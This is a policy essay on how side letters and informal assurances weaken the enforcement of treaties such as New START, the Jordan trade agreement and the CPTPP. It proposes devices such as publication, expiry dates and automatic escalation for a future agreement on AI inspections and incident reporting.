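Governments have long run arms control without courts. New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year and required regular exchanges of data. The two governments took their disagreements to a Bilateral Consultative Commission, which had no power to rule against either side. Each could leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. Because the treaty had no formal dispute settlement, a side letter promising to avoid it would have changed nothing.

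A country that breaks such a treaty risks the other side abandoning it too. This threat is strong when both countries value the limits, and a letter like Jordan's would not weaken it. In an agreement between two AI powers, it might deter a secret training run better than any tariff.

Withdrawal is much less useful against a small breach. A government is very unlikely to abandon a limit on superintelligence because an incident report came four days late, so it may do nothing, and its partner may then conclude that the deadline is not serious. Such disputes can last for years. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range. Years of consultations did not resolve the dispute, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Formal dispute settlement can provide a step between an informal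 complaint and the end of a treaty, but a side letter that discourages governments from taking that step leaves them with only those two options.

The best argument for tolerating a letter is political. According to VOA, Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. But Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports him saying after Shenzhen that he and Xi both want regulations. An administration with both views might accept binding limits only if it could tell its supporters that no foreign panel would ever enforce them. Representative Thomas described the politics of the Jordan letters similarly.

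Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". If a side letter made such a treaty possible, critics would have to compare the weakened treaty with having no treaty.

Suppose an agreement has a 10% chance of adoption without the letter and a 30% chance with it. The letter is then worth accepting if the weakened agreement keeps more than a third of the original's value. In the example above, an agreement that still prevented forbidden training runs but lost most of its incident reports might well meet that threshold.

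This defence has two problems. A government that insists on the letter may do so because it expects to break the agreement, which would make its signature worth less than the calculation assumes. The weakened agreement could also be worse than no agreement. If other countries relaxed their own precautions because they thought inspectors were watching A and B, when the inspectors were still waiting to be let in, the agreement would have made a secret project safer to run. The defence is strongest when the letter affects penalties but not inspections, because the other governments would still find out about a breach.

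### The European Commission's lenient year

For audit and reporting duties, the nearest real parallel to such a letter comes from EU law governing companies, not from a treaty between states. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that supply general-purpose AI models have had binding duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission, which enforces these duties, could not impose fines until a year later. In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that companies can sign and follow to show that they comply.

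The code's safety chapter resembles parts of the treaty proposals. It applies to developers of the most capable models, who have to assess severe risks, let independent evaluators test their models in many cases, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The deadline for a first report ranges from two days, for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure involving a model, to fifteen days for some other harms.

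The Commission assured signatories that, in the first year, the AI Office would not treat a company as having broken the code if it did not carry out every commitment immediately after signing. The office would assume that the company was acting in good faith and help it comply fully. The Commission said it would enforce the rules with fines from 2 August 2026.

Like Zoellick and Muasher, the Commission left the binding duties in place and said it preferred cooperation to punishment. It also offered leniency only to companies that signed the code, so the assurance was partly an inducement. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Nobody has shown that leniency persuaded any company to sign, and a company could have had other reasons, such as the simpler way to prove compliance that the code offers all signatories.

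The assurance probably did little to weaken the EU's formal enforcement, because the Commission could not have fined anyone that year anyway. It may still have weakened informal pressure. An official who has publicly promised to assume good faith will find it harder to criticise a company for a thin risk assessment or a late report, and that reluctance could continue into the second year.

Those habits matter more now that the Commission has its full powers. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, it has to send the company its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The period since August 2026 is too short to judge whether the Commission has stayed lenient past its deadline. That will be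 easier to judge once a signatory has missed an incident report or refused an evaluator and the Commission has had time to complete a case. Because the Commission announced an end date, outsiders will at least know that any later leniency goes beyond what it promised. The Jordan letters had no end date, so nobody could say when a government that still preferred consultations had waited too long.

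## How to limit enforcement openly, or prevent informal limits

The letters of July 2001 had no end date, no clear legal force and no definition of the formal procedures they discouraged. Governments that want to limit enforcement can settle all these points in a binding text. The best examples are side letters to the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), a trade agreement that eleven countries signed in Chile on 8 March 2018. Governments that want to stop informal assurances from weakening a clause also have several devices, but each has drawbacks and governments can find ways around all of them.

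### Vietnam's letters on labour and data

The CPTPP requires its members to protect basic labour rights, and members can enforce this duty through the agreement's general dispute procedure. In 2018 Vietnam was likely to face complaints because it allowed only unions within one official federation. It sent Australia a letter, which the Australian trade minister repeated in full and accepted the same day (Ciobo, 2018). Under the letter, Vietnam must carry out the whole labour chapter from the start. Australia can bring a complaint at once, and a panel can rule on it. But for three years Australia "shall refrain from seeking to suspend benefits", so it may not raise tariffs or impose other trade sanctions even if it wins. The period is five years for Article 19.3.1(a), which covers freedom of association and collective bargaining.

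After five years, Australia regains the right to seek sanctions. The Labour Council, a body of officials from the member governments, then has until the seventh anniversary to review any issues caused by the longer delay. The review does not extend the delay, because the letter preserves both governments' rights under the agreement.

Vietnam's letters on cybersecurity give it more protection. The New Zealand version, in the United Nations' *Exchange of letters* (2020), rules out the whole dispute procedure for five years. This exclusion covers measures under Vietnam's cybersecurity law that allegedly breach Article 14.11, on moving data across borders, or Article 14.13, on forcing companies to keep their computing facilities in the country. The two governments agreed to keep consulting on how to make the law consistent with the treaty.

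A third letter concerns the test data that makers of farm chemicals submit to regulators. In the version that Vietnam's trade minister, Nguyen (2023), sent to Britain, the five-year restraint starts only on the fifth anniversary of the CPTPP's entry into force for Vietnam. That entry into force was on 14 January 2019, which gives these dates:

| Vietnam's duty | What the other government gives up | Period | End |
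|---|---|---|---|
| Labour chapter in general | Sanctions | 3 years | January 2022 |
| Freedom of association and collective bargaining | Sanctions | 5 years | January 2024 |
| Data transfers and computing facilities, for cybersecurity measures | The whole dispute procedure | 5 years | January 2024 |
| Test data for farm chemicals | The whole dispute procedure | 5 years, from the fifth anniversary | January 2029 |

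Britain signed up to join the CPTPP in July 2023 and accepted similar letters. Badenoch (2023), then the trade secretary, agreed to a labour letter with only the five-year delay, counted from 2019. The delay would end in January 2024, but the UK government expected Britain to join in the second half of 2024 (*The accession of the UK to the CPTPP*, 2023), so the delay would expire before the letter took effect. The same was true of the cybersecurity letter that the UK government published. This probably happened because most of Britain's letters copied ones that existing members had exchanged. It was harmless because the delays ran from a fixed date. If they had started when Britain joined, they would have bound Britain for a full five years.

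### New Zealand's letters on investor claims

The government that took office in New Zealand in 2017 opposed investment arbitration, which the CPTPP provides for. It signed the agreement but exchanged side letters with individual members to exclude or restrict arbitration claims.

Mondaq's *New Zealand Signs Side Letters With Five CPTPP Members* describes two models. The letters with Australia and Peru exclude investor claims completely. In the exchange with Australia, Ciobo (2018) accepted that "No investor of New Zealand shall have recourse to dispute settlement against Australia", and that Australian investors would have none against New Zealand. Under the letters with Brunei, Malaysia and Vietnam, an investor must first spend six months seeking a settlement and can then go to arbitration only if the host government consents in that case.

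MFAT's *Investment and ISDS*, a page from New Zealand's foreign ministry, also lists letters with Chile and the United Kingdom, and says the seven letters cover about 80% of investment from CPTPP economies. According to Mondaq, Australia alone accounted for 80% in 2018. The figures may come from different years, but they suggest that the other six letters added little coverage. A critic in Scoop's *Capitulation in TPPA-11 raises fears of more to come* made a similar complaint at the time, but made an exception for Malaysia. The letters also don't change other treaties, so some investors can still bring claims under an older regional agreement.

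### Whether the letters themselves are enforceable

In a transcript on openparliament.ca, a Canadian official told a parliamentary committee that Canada had negotiated its CPTPP side letters "in order for them to be fully enforceable" through the agreement's dispute procedure. A committee member replied that no case about a side agreement had ever succeeded, and mentioned the labour case against Guatemala. Both statements could be true, since a government can have a right that nobody has successfully used. But the Guatemala case is a poor example because the disputed clause was in CAFTA's main text. The case shows that labour clauses are hard to enforce wherever negotiators put them.

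Some letters state whether they are binding. Vietnam's letter to Britain on electronic payments, which the UK government published, describes the exchange as an agreement "subject to dispute settlement under Chapter 28". Most of the others rely on standard treaty wording. The *Guidance Note* from Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, pairs treaty terms with their non-binding equivalents, and the Council of Europe has a similar list. Parties to a treaty "shall" do things and the text "enters into force", while participants in a non-binding text "will" do things and it "comes into effect".

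Vietnam's labour and cybersecurity letters use the first set of words. Nguyen's letter on farm chemicals uses the second. It sets out an "understanding" under which Britain "will refrain" from formal complaints, and does not state whether it is binding. Its terms are specific enough that it might still pass the tests for a waiver, so the choice of verbs is only a guide. American negotiators are similarly advised to write "intend to" or "expect to" when they do not want to be bound. Zoellick and Muasher used both verbs in their sentence on sanctions.

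### Limits in the treaty's own text

Negotiators can also limit enforcement openly in the treaty itself. Under the CPTPP's food-safety chapter, in the World Trade Institute's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership* (2018), members could not take a dispute about audit duties to a panel until one year after the agreement entered into force for the government they were accusing. The wait was two years for disputes about the scientific basis of food rules. Even after these periods, the complaining government must try technical consultations before going to a panel.

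Another clause, according to the World Trade Institute's text, would require Vietnam to give the other members a written report on its progress if it obtained extra time to protect test data for medicines. Vietnam would then have three more years free from formal disputes. The CPTPP members later suspended the medicine obligations, but the clause is a useful model because it requires a government to account for the extra time it receives.

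The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), an Asian trade agreement that includes China, has a much broader exclusion. A page from Vietnam's Ministry of Industry and Trade quotes the agreement's rule that "No Party shall have recourse to dispute settlement" over anything in the chapter on electronic commerce. The members can reconsider this after a general review. The rule leaves the chapter weak, but any company or legislator who reads it can see that.

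The Singapore-Australia trade agreement is more flexible. Its *Dispute Settlement* chapter provides that the rules and procedures "may be waived, varied or modified by mutual agreement". This is convenient when both governments want more time in a particular case. But the provision requires no signature, publication or other formality, so a government facing a complaint could argue that an exchange of vague letters was the mutual agreement. Letters like those of 2001 would be more dangerous under this chapter than under the Jordan treaty. A safer clause would allow changes only in a signed and published document that names the articles affected and the date the change ends.

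### Denying effect to outside understandings

A treaty could provide that no statement outside it limits a government's right to request an inspection, bring a complaint or impose a remedy, unless the parties adopt that statement as an amendment. A panel that received letters like Jordan's would have to ignore them. Amendments are deliberately difficult to make. The Department for Business and Trade's *Draft Explanatory Memorandum* explains that amending the CPTPP requires every member's written agreement and, in Britain, parliamentary scrutiny.

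Commercial contracts commonly include a clause saying that they can only be changed in writing. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court enforced one against a company that claimed its landlord had orally agreed to reschedule its debts, though the court accepted that estoppel could sometimes prevent enforcement. Such clauses are much less common in treaties. The nearest general rule is Article 41 of the Vienna Convention, which restricts what some members of a multilateral treaty can change between themselves. Those members may not damage the other members' rights, and they normally have to notify the others of the change.

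The clause would prevent governments from fixing small problems with a quick exchange of notes. Two governments determined to escape it could also sign a new treaty that overrides it. The larger weakness is that the clause only governs panels. If the Jordan letters had any effect, it was probably on officials deciding whether to complain, and a minister could still honour such an assurance even if no panel would recognise it.

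A modest version would require every side statement to carry a disclaimer, such as DFAT's model wording that a memorandum "does not create any legally binding rights or obligations". This would remove most of the legal doubt with almost no effort, but it would not change a minister's wish to avoid a quarrel.

### Publishing side instruments

Publishing a restraint lets legislators, companies and other treaty members see it before they rely on the clause it weakens. MFAT lists 26 side instruments to the CPTPP by partner and subject, with a copy of each. The UK government's *CPTPP* page covers both "agreements and understandings", so it can include non-binding texts. The WTO Secretariat has also compiled Britain's letters in an unofficial collection, *UK Accession to the CPTPP*.

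These lists have gaps. New Zealand's omits a letter with Britain on investor claims that the ministry's own investment page mentions. Governments can also disclose letters late. Scoop's *Revised TPP signatories organise their out-clauses* reported that New Zealand's letters would stay secret until the signing ceremony. A parliamentary committee did invite public comments on the later letter with Chile, according to Scoop's *Submissions Invited On Agreement Between Chile & New Zealand*.

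A published letter can also go unnoticed. The British memorandum to Parliament stated that members could use dispute settlement if another member did not uphold the labour chapter. Its paragraphs on labour do not mention Vietnam's letter, though other paragraphs describe side letters on cars and investment. The omission made little practical difference because the delay was about to expire, but a longer delay would have been worth mentioning.

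#### Registration with the United Nations

Article 102 of the UN Charter requires member states to register every treaty and international agreement with the UN Secretariat, which publishes them. A state may not invoke an unregistered agreement before a UN body, including the ICJ. On 30 November 2020, New Zealand registered the cybersecurity letter it had agreed with Vietnam. The United Nations' *Certificate of registration* (2020) records it as agreement number 56405. By then, the letter had been in effect for more than 22 months, over a third of its five-year restraint.

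Registration takes little effort, and governments have long done it. But the penalty for failing to register is weak. The ICJ held in *Qatar v. Bahrain* that late registration does not affect whether an agreement is binding, and the penalty does not apply before a trade panel, which is not a UN body. Article 102 also covers only agreements, so a government can avoid it by choosing non-binding words. Britain does not register its memoranda of understanding, and Inner Temple Library's *FAQ Treaties* (2024) states that Britain does not publish them either. The CPTPP understandings were evidently an exception.

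#### The American reporting rules of 2023

The United States has partly closed this gap. Since September 2023, the amended Case-Zablocki Act has required the State Department to report non-binding instruments to Congress at least once a month, along with binding agreements. The requirement covers non-binding instruments that could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on American foreign policy. The chair or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee can also make an instrument reportable by requesting it in writing. The department generally has to publish the texts.

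The American letter to Jordan would probably have qualified, because the House majority made its approval of a trade agreement depend on it. But a monthly report might have come too late, because the House voted on 31 July, eight days after the exchange, and a report on July's instruments would not have been due until August. A rule against voting on a treaty until the government certifies that it has disclosed every related assurance would address this timing problem better.

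The law also exempts non-binding instruments made under the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. This could be a serious gap for an AI agreement, since either might handle inspections of sensitive data centres. There would also be no text to report if an assurance were only spoken.

### Letting someone else open the case

A side assurance between two governments matters less if someone who did not give it can start a case. Investment arbitration lets the affected company do this, and the Rapid Response Labor Mechanism lets unions petition for a case. Under the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), no government has to make the first accusation. Inspectors who find that a country has broken its obligations must report this to the agency's director general, who must pass the report to the 35 governments on its board.

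Human Rights Watch proposed something similar for labour clauses. If the US Labor Department failed to investigate complaints properly, independent experts would take them over. A separate, government-funded body would help unions turn informal allegations into complaints that met the legal requirements. Human Rights Watch also wanted US labour inspections in other countries, and pointed out that the US food-safety service already sent inspectors abroad every year to check meat, poultry and eggs.

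Independent complaints cost money and reduce a government's control over its foreign policy. Some will be weak or politically motivated, so the body that receives them needs a way to reject them early. Governments can regain control without changing the rules, by cutting the body's budget or appointing a cautious director. They can also remove the right itself. In the investor letters, New Zealand and its partners took away a right that the treaty had given to companies, and the companies had no vote on the change. A treaty that gives outsiders the right to complain therefore also needs to restrict how governments can withdraw that right.

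### Deadlines that require no new decision

Human Rights Watch's *A Way Forward for Workers' Rights in US Free Trade Accords* argued that the 2001 letter had "effectively eliminated" the equal treatment of labour and commercial clauses under the Jordan agreement. This overstates the letter, which covers both kinds of clause and does not rule out a complaint. But the paper's main remedy would counter inaction whatever its cause, because it would require a government to proceed in most places where a treaty says it "may".

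Under the proposal, a government would have to request consultations once its own labour office had found a violation. The two governments would then have 60 days to agree a plan that closely followed the office's recommendations. If they failed to do so, or if the accused government had not fully carried out the plan after 180 days, the complaining government would have to start formal dispute settlement. The same two deadlines would then apply again, and missing either would require a panel.

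A panel would follow after 120 days if the governments never agreed on a plan. It would follow after 480 days if they agreed on a plan on the last permitted day of both stages and the accused government carried out neither plan. If consultations with Jordan had begun at the start of October 2006, just after the unions' complaint, a panel would have been due between January 2007 and January 2008.

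No US trade agreement is known to have adopted the full sequence. Its weak point is the first step, because a labour office that does not want a case can decide that there was no violation. Human Rights Watch wanted independent experts available as a backup for this reason. Two friendly governments could also declare a poor plan satisfactory, and a treaty might allow them to pause proceedings. Under the Singapore-Australia agreement, the parties can agree to suspend a tribunal's work, and the tribunal's authority normally lapses if the suspension lasts more than 12 months.

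The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a strong version of this device. Once a participant formally complained to the UN Security Council, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so inaction led to enforcement. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, though Russia and China disputed that the move was valid. The process still depended on a participant choosing to start it. Iran had begun to exceed the deal's limits in 2019, but the three governments complained only weeks before their right to do so expired.

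### An end date for any restraint

With an expiry date, a government has time to prepare and everyone knows when normal enforcement will resume. Vietnam's labour letter is a good model because it postpones sanctions but keeps the labour obligations, the right to complain and the panel process in place. A panel ruling during the first three years could have embarrassed Vietnam and guided its reforms without reducing its exports.

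When a restraint expires, a government regains the right to enforce but may still choose not to use it. No formal CPTPP labour case against Vietnam is publicly known. In April 2024, three months after the longer delay ended, NZCTU's *Priorities for the General Review of the CPTPP* (2024), a submission from New Zealand's trade unions, asked the members to examine what impact "(if any)" the labour chapter had had. Governments can also renew a restraint or add another. The farm-chemicals letter shows how a five-year limit can postpone enforcement until the tenth year. A single final date for all delays would prevent this, as would a rule that any extension requires a published progress report and the consent of all members.

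### Would governments still sign?

The main objection to these devices is that governments will refuse a treaty they cannot quietly soften. Some evidence supports this. Representative Thomas said the Jordan agreement would not have reached the House floor without the letters. Mondaq credited the CPTPP's side letters with keeping the dispute over investor claims from blocking the whole agreement. RCEP's members left electronic commerce out of dispute settlement, and fewer of them might have accepted a stricter chapter.

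These cases support flexibility, but they do not show that it has to be informal. Vietnam joined the CPTPP with written, dated exemptions. New Zealand obtained permanent ones and published them. Even the Jordan letters had to be public to reassure members of Congress, so a disclosure rule would not have hindered their supporters.

The objection is much stronger against mandatory escalation and independent complaints, because these permanently take decisions away from governments. No treaty contains Human Rights Watch's full sequence, possibly because governments find it unacceptable. Governments give up much less by accepting publication and expiry dates. If a government rejects even those, its partners learn something useful about how it expects to behave.

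Negotiators could offer a generous grace period at the start in return for automatic enforcement later. This would give time to a government that doubts its ability to comply, but offer less than a government that never intended to comply would want. Leaders could still accept the early benefits and withdraw when automatic enforcement begins.

### Devices for inspections and incident reports

The best starting point for inspections of AI data centres is a routine schedule like that of American food inspectors, because an annual visit does not imply suspicion. The inspectorate itself should be required to report any refused visit to all members, as IAEA inspectors are. A refusal is easy to establish, so it can safely trigger an automatic response. For example, members could suspend chip shipments to the site after ten days unless a large majority votes against the suspension. No government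 would then have to file a complaint, which an assurance between two governments might discourage, but the suppliers would still have to stop the shipments. Negotiators could apply a one-year delay like the CPTPP's to disputes about audits, provided that the visits began at once.

Automatic penalties suit incident reports less well. A laboratory that expects a penalty for every late report has a reason not to report at all, and deciding whether an event counts as an incident often requires judgment. A permanent secretariat could receive the reports, ask for missing ones and publish how many arrived late without revealing sensitive details. Laboratory staff should be able to contact it directly, since they may be the only people outside the government who know about a hidden incident. Mandatory escalation would make sense for deliberate concealment or repeated failures. A grace period could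 be modelled on Vietnam's labour letter, with reports due from the first day and penalties postponed to a fixed date.
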